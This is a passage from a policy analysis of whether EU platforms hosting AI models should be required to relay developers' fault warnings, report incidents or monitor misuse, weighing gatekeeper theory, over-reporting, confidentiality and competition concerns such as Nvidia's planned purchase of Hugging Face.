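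Confidentiality and data protection also limit what P can share. S's instructions to the model may be a trade secret, and P's contract with S will usually restrict what P can reveal, though a warning often needs only the model version and the effect. Sharing evidence about a suspected abuser with another cloud is harder, because an account name or network address may be personal data. The GDPR's recitals recognise network security as a legitimate interest, which helps when the suspect is a hacker. For other kinds of misuse, P would have to show that it had a legitimate interest in sharing the data, and would bear the risk that its suspicion was wrong.

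### Proposed changes to reporting

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus on data and cybersecurity, separate from the amendments to the AI Act that the EU adopted in July 2026. The proposal would let companies file reports under NIS2, DORA and the GDPR through a single website run by ENISA, so a cloud company would not have to describe the same intrusion on several forms. Companies would have to notify the data protection authority of a data breach only if it posed a high risk to people, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The proposal would not require companies to report misuse of a model, and the website would not cover reports of serious incidents under the AI Act.

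In January 2026 the Commission also proposed amendments to NIS2, mainly to simplify compliance and the supervision of companies operating in several countries. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* lists a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act among the year's other developments. The Commission had announced that law mainly as a way to expand Europe's data-centre capacity.

### Which AI risks each law misses

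The table covers duties to report, warn or act on complaints, and leaves out voluntary reports.

| Law | Platform covered | Trigger | Who receives the report or warning | AI risks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 16 | All hosts | A notice about a specific illegal item | The host, which must tell the complainant its decision | Faults in lawful models |
| DSA, Article 18 | All hosts | Awareness of a suspected crime that threatens life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | Other misuse, and anything nobody at the host becomes aware of |
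| DSA, Article 32 | Larger platforms where consumers buy from traders | Awareness that a trader sold something illegal | Consumers who bought it in the past six months | Risks to business customers |
| Regulation 2019/1020 | Online services through which somebody sells a product | A request or order from an authority | The authority, or visitors to the site | Faults in models, and risks unknown to the authority |
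| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large cloud providers | A significant security incident or cyber threat | The CSIRT or authority for incidents; affected customers for both | Misuse and bias without a security breach |
| DORA | Cloud suppliers to financial firms, mostly through contracts | A major security incident at the financial firm | The firm's supervisor and, in some cases, its clients | Bad decisions by a model that nobody has tampered with |
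| Cyber Resilience Act | Platforms that make software products | An exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | A CSIRT, ENISA and affected users | Bias, most misuse, and flaws in models the platform only hosts |
| GDPR | Platforms that process personal data | A personal data breach | The controller, then the data protection authority | Harm without a data breach |

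## The case for and against a duty to share information

Platform P could warn the 40 firms that use the faulty version of M's model, but EU law mostly doesn't require it to. Whether lawmakers should change that depends on which duty they would impose. A duty to warn would require P to share information about faults and threats it already knows about. A duty to monitor would also require P to look for them. Most of the arguments for a duty support warning more strongly than monitoring, and several of the objections apply only to monitoring.

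### Gatekeepers and cheapest cost avoiders

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman examined laws that hold third parties responsible for failing to stop someone else's misconduct. He defined a gatekeeper as a private party that can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who can refuse to certify false accounts.

Kraakman sets four conditions for gatekeeper liability. First, the misconduct must be serious, and ordinary penalties must fail to deter it. Second, gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to intervene. Third, they must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, regardless of what alternatives wrongdoers have in the market. Fourth, the law must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

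Misuse of hosted models plausibly meets the first condition, since a fraudster who pays with a stolen card from another country has little to fear from the courts. The other three are open to dispute. Kraakman also distinguishes "bouncers", who keep wrongdoers out, from "chaperones", who watch over a continuing relationship. A managed model service can be a chaperone because it handles every request, while a repository can be little more than a bouncer because it cannot monitor how a model is used once somebody downloads it.

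Governments already rely on intermediaries in other industries. Heim and colleagues mention airlines, which have to verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board, and banks, which have to keep records and help stop illicit payments. They argue that compute providers should have legal obligations alongside the rules for AI developers. One of their reasons is that regulators now depend heavily on what developers report about themselves, and developers have growing incentives to obscure the results.

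Kraakman's theory suits misuse better than it suits the parental-leave fault, where nobody intended harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offers a more useful test for accidents in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argues that, within the limits of justice, accident law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. It can do this by making the "cheapest cost avoider" pay for accidents, which gives that party a reason to prevent them whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

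Suppose the paired-CV test costs €1,500 to run. M could run it once before releasing the new version, whereas the 40 firms would spend €60,000 if each ran it separately. So M is the cheapest avoider of the fault. But once S has found the fault, P can warn its 40 customers for perhaps €500 of staff time, while M may not know who they are. P is then the cheapest avoider of further harm. Calabresi's test therefore supports a duty on P to pass on the warning much more than it supports making P liable for the bias in M's model.

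In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test as which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. P does less well by this standard because it may not know which customers rank people. A sensible duty would require P to deliver the warning and let each customer judge how serious the fault is for its own product.

### What only the platform can see

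Platforms deal with many customers, so they can combine reports that mean little separately. Suppose each of the 40 firms has a 5% chance of noticing the fault and reporting it in any given month. One firm alone would take 20 months on average to do so. If all 40 report to P, it has an 87% chance of hearing from at least one of them within a month and a 60% chance of hearing from two or more. With two or more reports, the problem starts to look more like a fault in the model than one customer's mistake.

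M would have the same advantage if all 40 firms reported to it. Developers of closed models often have customers of their own, and Anthropic, not Microsoft, operates Claude even in Microsoft's catalogue. Meyers and colleagues also observe that most platforms don't seem to demand exclusivity, so a developer can sell one model through several clouds. Each cloud then sees only some of the model's users, while the developer may receive reports from all of them.

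The case for a duty to share is strongest for open-weight models on a managed service. A developer that has published its weights may have no contact with the people who use the model through Amazon or Microsoft, and it receives none of their traffic. Platforms can also see when a customer switches between models. If a customer asks one model for help with an attack, gets a refusal and tries three others in the same catalogue, each developer would see at most one attempt, and only the platform could connect all four.

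Schnurr wants suppliers to tell their customers about serious incidents in other AI systems that use the same input. A hosting platform is well placed to do this because it serves all of those customers, but there is little public evidence that platforms combine information across customers. The case for a duty to monitor rests mainly on what platforms could detect, whereas they would need only a customer list to fulfill a duty to warn, and they certainly have one.

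### Who pays for a warning and who benefits

A platform that sends a warning bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose P's warning would prevent €200,000 of harm to job applicants and the firms that screen them. Sending it would cost P €500 in staff time and an expected €20,000 in lost sales and strained relations with M, and would bring in €5,000 of extra business from grateful customers. P would lose €15,500 by sending the warning, even though the harm prevented is much larger than that loss. Economists call the benefit to others a positive externality, and a legal duty is one way to make companies take it into account.

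These invented figures may understate P's reasons to warn. Cloud companies sell reliability, and a customer who later learns that P kept quiet might leave. Schnurr adds that firms building high-risk systems have a commercial reason to choose suppliers that help them comply with the law. Companies sometimes report flaws quickly without waiting for a regulator, as OpenAI did to JFrog, although OpenAI also needed JFrog's software to be secure for its own tests.

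These incentives work best when the victim is a paying customer. AWS has good reason to tell a company that somebody has stolen its access keys, since the company would otherwise face a large bill and blame AWS. Job applicants don't pay P, and women whose photos strangers have turned into fake nudes with a tool on Hugging Face don't pay Hugging Face, so neither group can take its business elsewhere. The economic case for a duty is therefore strongest where the harm falls on people who aren't the platform's customers.

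Javadi and colleagues argue from fairness that platforms have some responsibility because cloud companies profit from their customers' AI work. The argument supports that responsibility, but it doesn't show that a duty to share information would work. It also applies poorly to a free repository run by volunteers.

### People without a contract

Contracts could impose many of the same obligations as a law. S could ask P to promise prompt warnings, and P could ask the same of M. But a small firm like S usually has to accept a cloud company's standard terms. Schnurr acknowledges that differences in bargaining power and information may stop the parties from resolving every problem by agreement.

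There is some evidence that firms struggle to get the information they need. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a 2025 interview study, found that companies broadly welcomed the AI Act, but those dealing with high-risk systems reported extra difficulty in obtaining information for compliance, especially when they worked with open-source models. Contracts probably help least in these cases, because a firm that downloads a model may never speak to its developer. Because the evidence comes from interviews, it can't establish how common the problem is.

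Better contracts might reduce the problem between S, P and M. Schnurr suggests that agreements specify what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide information. But no contract connects P to the second cloud that hosts M's model, or to the applicants whom D has rejected. If P learns that an abuser has moved to another cloud, neither P's customers nor the other cloud can hold P to a promise to share that information.

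A duty on P would help D only if S passed P's message on. Meyers and colleagues propose a broader principle, under which each company in the chain would be responsible for ensuring that all of them have the information they need. They hope this would discourage companies from blaming each other after an incident. The principle would cover S as well as P, but a duty this broad is harder to enforce. If 40 firms never hear of a fault, M, P and S could each plausibly claim that someone else should have told those firms.

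### Misuse could move elsewhere

Kraakman's third condition is the hardest for a duty to monitor to meet. Someone blocked by one platform can download an open-weight model, find a smaller host or use a cloud in another country. After Civitai banned models of real people, 404 Media found roughly a seventh as many of them on Hugging Face as Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The two counts used different methods, and other copies probably moved to sites that nobody checked. The ban evidently displaced a good deal of the activity, but it may also have ended some.

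For language models, much depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated an average gap of about three months in October 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months in December 2025. These estimates are about a year old and reflect general abilities, so the current gap for a specific kind of misuse may be quite different.

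Open models can catch up quickly in part because developers learn from each other. Meyers and colleagues describe distillation, in which developers use a large model to train a smaller one that produces similar results with far less computing power. They suggest that this and other borrowed techniques helped the Chinese company DeepSeek build strong models quickly and at relatively low cost.

Suppose open-weight models trail closed models by six months. In January, a closed model becomes the first that can reliably write attacks on a certain kind of software. Platforms monitor its use and cut off people who abuse it. In July, an open-weight model reaches the same level, and attackers can run it on private hardware without monitoring. Monitoring has given defenders six months to repair the software. That is enough if the repairs take four months, but if they take a year, the defenders will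 be exposed for the remaining six months.

Attackers who rely on open models would also stay about six months behind defenders who use the best closed ones, as long as the gap lasted. But a delay is worth much less when defenders can't use the time to fix anything. People already make sexual deepfakes with open image generators, and six months of extra monitoring on a closed model would do nothing about those.

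Moving elsewhere also takes effort. Running a large open-weight model requires expensive chips, and many people who misuse AI want a tool that works in the browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin received hundreds of sexual requests on Hugging Face demos that they had not advertised for that purpose. Some of those users would presumably have given up if the popular demos had refused them. Monitoring can therefore reduce casual misuse even if skilled attackers go elsewhere.

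Foreign clouds are a more serious problem for rules about very large training runs, because the few companies that train such models can afford to relocate. Heim and colleagues believe that their scheme depends on several countries adopting it together, and that other governments' privacy concerns would make this difficult. They also warn that the scheme could make it harder for US cloud companies to sell abroad, particularly to public bodies.

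The risk that customers will move to foreign clouds is a weak objection to a duty to warn them about faults. S has no reason to move to avoid hearing that its recruitment tool discriminates against parents, and it might even prefer a platform that had to tell it.

### Too many reports

If the law punishes a platform for missing a real problem but not for raising a false alarm, the platform will report almost everything. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the economist Előd Takáts analyses this effect among banks, which have to report transactions that may involve money laundering. He shows that excessive fines for missed cases can lead banks to report so many innocent transactions that their reports become less useful to investigators.

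Suppose a report costs P an amount *c*, and P pays a fine *F* if it fails to report a case that turns out to be real. If the probability that a case is real is *p*, not reporting it has an expected cost of *pF*, so P saves money by reporting whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*F*. If a report costs €20 and the fine is €100,000, P will report any case with more than a one-in-5,000 chance of being real.

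A regulator might want reports only of cases with at least a 5% chance. To achieve that through the fine alone, it would have to lower the fine to €400, too little to persuade a large cloud company to search for anything. Takáts suggests combining lower fines with a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of about €5,000 would set the threshold at 5% without changing the fine. But charging companies thousands of euros to report a danger would be hard to defend in public, and it would deter small platforms most.

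This problem is worse for suspected misuse, because classifiers produced about a thousand false alerts for each real one in the earlier calculation. Each unnecessary report may also put an honest customer under suspicion. For example, several platforms could list a security firm as a likely attacker because it tests its own systems.

Faults in models are easier to handle because somebody can often check them before sending a warning. For example, M or P could reproduce the result of S's test on 200 pairs of CVs. If the law required a warning only after a repeatable test had confirmed a fault, companies would send fewer pointless warnings, but P could avoid the duty by never running the test. A deadline for checking credible reports would reduce that temptation, though P would still have some discretion over what counts as credible.

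Customers can also receive too many warnings. A firm that uses 30 outside components and gets one notice a month for each has to read more than one every working day, and may soon start to ignore them. Schnurr suggests judging each request that a customer sends to a supplier partly by how strongly the supplier's product affects the risks of the finished system. Platforms could apply a similar test to warnings, but they would need to know more about what their customers build.

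### Confidentiality

Customers have strong reasons to keep their prompts private. A bank's prompts may contain clients' financial details, and a start-up's instructions to a model may be its most valuable trade secret. When Anthropic required retention and possible human review for Claude Fable 5, it had to offer large customers alternatives within months. This is fairly good evidence that some customers will resist monitoring even when the developer says it is for safety.

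The objection is much weaker for a warning about a fault, which needn't name any customer, than for evidence about a suspected abuser, which may include prompts.

In the United States, mandatory monitoring could also conflict with the Constitution. In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology), Lu (2025) considers what would happen if the government compelled compute providers to reveal their customers' AI work. She notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing. A law requiring access to data protected in these ways could force the companies to break their promises and weaken their own security.

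In January 2024, the US Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required American cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details. Lu has little objection to reporting these facts, but she worries that the draft didn't specify how to determine what a model could do, so a company might have had to examine the customer's data or the model itself. President Trump has since revoked one of the two executive orders behind the draft.

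Lu's first argument relies on the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally cover searches by private companies, but Lu argues that a cloud company may count as an agent of the government if it has no reason of its own to monitor. American courts apply a "third-party doctrine", under which people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Lu accepts that the doctrine may cover figures on computing use, but argues that it does not cover content that customers have encrypted, because they have taken active steps to keep it private.

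The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak. Lu treats computer code as a form of expression, so an order to write a decryption tool would be compelled speech. By her account, companies could still have to report routine facts such as the computing power used or the length of a training run. A requirement to give subjective opinions about a customer's model would be more legally doubtful.

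Apple made a similar argument about compelled code in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking an attacker's iPhone. The government withdrew its demand before the court ruled on Apple's objection. Lu's argument also seems weaker for managed model services than for compute providers. Amazon and Microsoft already scan many customers' prompts for their own reasons, which makes it harder to call them agents of the government.

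Neither amendment applies to EU lawmakers, who instead have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter protects private life, personal data and the freedom to conduct a business, but allows proportionate restrictions. The ban on general monitoring duties also limits what lawmakers can require of hosts. Lu's distinction between usage figures and content is still useful in Europe, because a duty to share only usage figures would be much easier to justify as proportionate.

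### Small and non-commercial repositories

A duty to monitor has fixed costs that large companies can absorb more easily. Suppose compliance requires one reviewer, paid €60,000 a year. For P, with 5,000 paying customers, that is €12 per customer. A university group that runs a free repository has no customers to charge and might close it. Meyers and colleagues point out that flexible rules can also burden small firms, which may need more help to work out what a broad principle requires.

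Lawmakers could exempt small platforms, as the Digital Services Act does for many of its duties, but size is a poor measure of the harm a platform can cause. Civitai, for example, had only a handful of staff in 2023. An exemption would also make displacement worse, because people would know where they could upload models without scrutiny.

A duty to warn is much easier to meet, since a repository can post a notice and message registered users automatically. The main difficulty is that many repositories let people download models without an account. Requiring registration would make warnings more effective, but it would also create a record of who had downloaded what, to which some researchers would reasonably object. A machine-readable notice would avoid the need for such a record, because a user's own tools could check for it before loading the model.

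Developers may also become less willing to publish their models. Meyers and colleagues argue that the AI Act could already discourage openness, because developers that release their weights find it hard to monitor how people use them and may still have obligations connected with that use. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted a letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models unduly. According to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, 25 companies signed it, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. They argued that such models widen access and promote competition. Several signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome because they publish these models, host them or sell hardware for them. A requirement to pass on warnings would hardly restrict open models, though a requirement to control how people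 use them might do so.

### Suppliers could leave high-risk markets

Schnurr worries that suppliers would withdraw from areas such as medicine, but he is predicting the effect of rules that don't apply yet, and he cites no supplier that has withdrawn. Microsoft, one of the companies that supported his paper, would probably have to share information with many customers under a broad duty, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

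The prediction is plausible for a platform that earns little from high-risk customers. If P makes €30,000 a year from firms like S and expects to spend €10,000 on their requests, it will keep serving them. If it also fears a lawsuit that could cost anywhere between nothing and €1 million, a clause forbidding recruitment uses may look safer. P would then stop serving these firms because of the uncertain liability, not the expense of handling their requests. Schnurr therefore asks for guidance on which requests are legitimate, and thinks even imprecise thresholds may be better than open-ended uncertainty.

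A duty to warn every customer who uses a faulty version would weaken suppliers' incentive to avoid high-risk customers. P would have to send the same message whether or not S was among the recipients, so banning recruitment tools would save it almost nothing. Schnurr would probably dislike this, because it would extend the duty beyond high-risk systems. But if the duty costs suppliers little enough, applying it to all customers may do less damage than applying it only to a group they can avoid.

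Withdrawal is also sometimes the right outcome, because a supplier that can't explain how its model fails, and won't help investigate when it does, is a poor choice for a medical device.

### Conflicts of interest

If the law made developers report faults to the platform, cloud companies that also sell their own models would learn about their rivals' weaknesses before the public did. They could delay a warning about their own model or rush one about a rival's. They could also learn which products their customers were planning. For example, a customer that tells the platform it is building a recruitment tool, so that it can receive relevant warnings, reveals its plans to a company that might build the same tool.

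Competition law also restricts what rival platforms may tell each other. A conversation about an abusive account could turn into one about prices or customers. Meyers and colleagues want guidelines on what companies may share to reduce risk, and legal certainty for companies that follow them. Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have only a limited effect on competition, because it covers a few large providers and customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more. A duty on every model catalogue would affect many more companies.

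Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face shows how quickly a platform's interests can change. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the company. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) notes that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Delangue had also called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

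Nvidia promised to keep Hugging Face open to all developers, clouds and chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) quoted Huang's assurance that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. The article also reported a concern that Nvidia could make models on the site run fastest on its own chips. Rival chip designers use Hugging Face to test and improve their products, and may be less willing to do so once Nvidia owns it.

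Nvidia would have several interests in the information Hugging Face receives. It publishes its own Nemotron models and, according to Huang, contributes more open models and data to the site than anyone else. It has also invested in Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that reported a serious flaw in its open-weight model to Hugging Face would be reporting it to the owner of a competing model. Records of which companies download which models could also help Nvidia's sales staff. Nvidia might not misuse the information, but other companies would have to decide what to share without knowing whether it would.

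OpenAI made such a decision in the same week, announcing that its models would no longer be available in Cursor, a coding tool, from November. It did so because SpaceX had bought Cursor's maker and OpenAI could not be sure that the new owner would respect its contract. If developers reacted to Nvidia's purchase in the same way, Hugging Face would host fewer of their models and receive fewer of their warnings. A legal duty could keep some information flowing, but only from developers that stayed on the site.

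The US Justice Department has begun asking about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 28 October 2026). *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, the Reuters report carried by NDTV, says officials asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* adds that they are examining how Nvidia could use the platform to harm rivals. The reports rely on two unnamed people, and the inquiry may not lead to any action.

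EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the purchase still needed regulators' approval and that the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. Huang had left Nvidia on 12 November and, according to the same report, returned as chief executive on 1 December. Nvidia's promises of neutrality came from Huang personally as well as from the company, so his brief absence showed how much those promises depend on who runs it.

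Competition authorities could make neutrality a condition of approval, which would be more reliable than a promise in a blog post. But a condition about chips and clouds might not cover reports of faults. Neutrality in handling those reports would require Hugging Face to keep them from the Nvidia staff who develop and sell competing products, and someone outside the company to check that it did.

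## Forms a duty could take

Lawmakers could place a light duty on platform P, such as signing a standard contract, or a heavy one, such as verifying who its customers are. The table compares five options, from lightest to heaviest. Most of their supporters don't suggest deadlines, so the times in the table for relaying warnings and reporting incidents are illustrative.

| | Contract terms | Incident hub | Relaying warnings | Reporting incidents | Customer checks |
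|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies that sign | Companies that join | Platforms that host models | Managed model services | Compute providers |
| Trigger | Whatever the contract names | An incident or fault that a member finds | A developer's safety warning | A serious incident the platform learns of | A new account or a very large job |
| Content | Test results, known limits, updates, logs | A report in a standard format | The developer's warning, unedited | What happened, the model version, the response | Identity, payment details, computing power used |
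| Recipient | The other party | Members and authorities, with a summary for the public | Every customer that used the affected version | The national authority and the developer | The platform's own files; authorities on lawful request |
| Deadline | As agreed | Once a fix exists, or after a fixed period | One working day | 15 days, less for deaths | Before the service starts |
| Safeguards | Confidentiality clauses | Hiding who reported; rules on what rivals may discuss | Developers don't see the customer list | A report is no admission of fault; no duty to search | A deletion date and limits on access |
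| Change to EU law | None | None while it is voluntary | A new duty in the AI Act | Wider reporting duties in the AI Act | A new law |

### Model contract terms

The AI Office can already recommend voluntary terms for the agreements that Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires between S and its suppliers. Schnurr wants these terms to set out, for each duty on high-risk systems, what information a supplier should share and through which channel. For the accuracy duty, for example, M could agree to explain how its model's performance varies between uses and what might make it worse. For the data quality duty, it could agree to share its bias test results. The documentation form in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models would be a starting point.

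Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) makes the supplier, M, answerable to S, so it provides no separate legal basis for giving very sensitive information to a regulator instead of S. He thinks official guidance could solve this problem. That seems optimistic, because guidance can interpret a duty but can hardly change to whom a company owes it. A trusted third party is easier to arrange, since S and M can appoint one in their contract.

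Companies also need a reason to adopt voluntary terms. Many use the European Commission's standard clauses for sending personal data outside the EU because the clauses give the transfer a legal basis. Terms for AI suppliers would offer no comparable benefit unless the Commission accepted them as sufficient proof of compliance with Article 25(4). Meyers and colleagues expect that smaller firms may still struggle to get every supplier's consent, even with a template.

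### A shared incident hub

Meyers and colleagues propose that the industry build a common database of AI incidents. Developers and authorities would see the details, researchers could apply for access, and the public would see less. Platforms would help distribute the entries to their customers. If the industry built nothing, the Commission could consider intervening, though the paper doesn't specify how.

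Databases of AI incidents already exist, but they rely largely on user reports, and their entries are often too vague or inconsistent to compare. Incidents are also hard to count, since the parental-leave fault could be counted as one incident or 40. Meyers and colleagues suggest two models from other fields.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system assigns numbers to publicly known software flaws. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it with US government funding. More than 400 organisations can issue numbers, including software companies for flaws in their own products. Each entry lists the affected versions, so a program can check them against the software a company has installed. The system gained about 40,000 entries in 2024.

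CVE depends on one government for its funding and nearly stopped in April 2025, when MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire. US officials extended the contract at the last moment. The US standards agency, NIST, adds severity scores to CVE entries in a separate database, but it fell behind on analyzing new entries in early 2024 and accumulated a backlog of thousands of them.

Another weakness, which matters more for hosted models, is that companies often issued no number for flaws they repaired on their own cloud servers, because customers had nothing to install. Microsoft began publishing numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services only in 2024. P could likewise replace M's faulty version overnight, and employer D would never learn that three months of rankings had been unfair. An AI hub would therefore need entries for faults already fixed.

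The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started in 2007, collects flight data and staff's own reports of mistakes. MITRE also holds this data, and the FAA has agreed not to use it to punish anyone. According to a 2021 audit by the US transport department's inspector general, 41 airlines took part, covering 99% of American airline operations. The auditors also concluded that the FAA still needed to improve at predicting risks, deciding which mattered most and telling people about them.

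In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people and showing how serious that weakness can be. Investigators found that aeroplanes and helicopters had already come too close together around the same airport 15,214 times in just over three years. The FAA had access to this information but had not acted on the pattern. A hub for AI incidents would need someone responsible for reading the reports, with the authority to demand a response.

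The companies involved would also be harder to protect. Removing an airline's name from a report hides the airline, but a useful AI report has to name the faulty version, which identifies M. The hub could conceal only that S or P had complained. M therefore has more to fear from a hub than an airline has from ASIAS, and might not join a voluntary one.

### Relaying developers' warnings

Under a relay duty, a platform would forward a model developer's warning to everyone who had used the affected version. The platform wouldn't have to judge whether the warning was right, and the developer wouldn't learn who the platform's customers were. Meyers and colleagues describe platforms as potential distributors of such information, but they don't propose a legal duty.

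The EU already has a similar duty for consumer goods. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, an online marketplace that knows of a safety recall must directly notify the consumers who bought the product there. Lawmakers could extend this duty to AI models and business customers.

A platform could limit the number of messages by using its records of who uses which version to send customers only the warnings relevant to them. If it hosted 200 models and developers issued three warnings a year for each, a customer using two models would get six messages a year, rather than the 600 it would get if every warning went to everyone.

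A platform required only to relay a model developer's warnings has nothing to relay if the developer issues no warning. Lawmakers could require the developer to issue one once it has confirmed a fault, or require the platform to warn customers itself if the developer has not answered a credible report within, say, ten working days. The second option would expose the platform to complaints from the developer, so the platform would need protection from liability for warnings it sent in good faith.

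### Reporting serious incidents

A reporting duty would require platforms to send information to the authorities. Neither of CERRE's papers proposes one, though it would help fill the gap that Meyers and colleagues identified in the AI Act's duties to report serious incidents. Even outside the high-risk rules, EU market surveillance law requires providers of AI systems to inform the authorities if they have reason to believe a system presents a risk. But, as Schnurr points out, it doesn't require them to set up monitoring. In the United States, the Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

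The effect of a reporting duty would depend heavily on when P counts as having learned of an incident. P often hears about harm only from S, and in many cases S will have to report it anyway once the high-risk rules apply. If all 40 firms, M and P each reported the same fault, an authority would receive 42 reports. A common reference number, like a CVE number, would let officials group them. P's report would be most useful when the harm involved a customer outside the high-risk rules, because it might be the only report.

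### Identifying customers and keeping records

Heim and colleagues propose customer checks on companies that rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The US government had planned to begin with foreign customers, and Heim and colleagues would extend the checks to American ones. Applying the same duty to every user of a model catalogue would go well beyond their proposal.

An EU version would have to withstand a challenge in the Court of Justice, which in 2014 struck down the Data Retention Directive for interfering too broadly with privacy. The directive had required telecoms companies to keep records of nearly everybody's communications, and a duty to keep records on every person who sends a prompt would be open to the same objection. It would be much easier to defend a duty limited to the few companies that rent thousands of chips.

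The American plan, published in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), shows how many details such a duty involves. Besides reporting on AI training, as described earlier, cloud companies would have had to verify foreign customers' identities. They could have kept a foreign reseller only if it ran equivalent checks, and if the government asked for the reseller's procedures, they would have had ten days to provide a copy. JD Supra's *Deadline to Comment on Proposed Rules* adds that companies would have needed a plan for customers whose identity they couldn't verify.

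The proposal was broad in some places and narrow in others. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, it covered services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined". That clearly includes rented machines, but may not include an API for a model the platform has already installed. The law firm also warned that compliance would take significant work and that the definition of a risky model might cover every sufficiently large one. Yet Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) reported that foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies would be exempt, so a customer might have avoided the checks by signing up with one. The government was also considering exemptions for companies with good safeguards against abuse.

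The public could comment on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024. The Commerce Department does not appear to have adopted it since, and American policy has shifted to the narrower question of whether Chinese companies may rent chips that they aren't allowed to buy.

### American rules on remote access to chips

US export rules stopped companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but apparently not from renting time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

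The House of Representatives tried to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government apply export controls to remote use as well as to physical shipments. A similar bill passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reported that the new bill passed in January by 369 to 22, and that the industry expected stricter identity checks to raise costs and possibly cause privacy problems. The bill was still pending in the Senate in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but not the Remote Access Security Act.

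The Commerce Department's interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, or a smaller number of newer chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

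National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the rule, a chip seller is expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its own customers, including who owns them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a violation.

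EU lawmakers could adopt that presumption to stop platforms from protecting themselves by ignoring reports. If P refused to examine a credible report of a fault, the law could treat P as if it had confirmed the fault. This would be reasonable for a large cloud company but harsh for a volunteer with no means of testing models.

WilmerHale doubts whether existing law authorises everything in the American rule, because the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover computing services. The department had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised many companies. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027.

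These measures address who gets computing power, so they are a poor guide to sharing information about faults. A data centre operator could comply fully and still have no reason to tell anyone that a model discriminates against parents.

### China and California

China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media, have placed duties on app stores since January 2023. Stores must check that deep synthesis apps have completed the required safety assessments and registrations, and must warn, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Since September 2025, labelling rules have also required stores to ask, before listing an app, whether it generates content with AI and, if so, to examine how it labels that content.

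There is little evidence on compliance. Apple removed many ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store in August 2023, shortly before separate rules on generative AI took effect, which suggests that distributors take the threat of enforcement seriously. In June 2025 China's internet regulator announced that a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. These figures come from the government itself, predate the labelling rules, and don't show what share of apps complied or how carefully app stores checked them.

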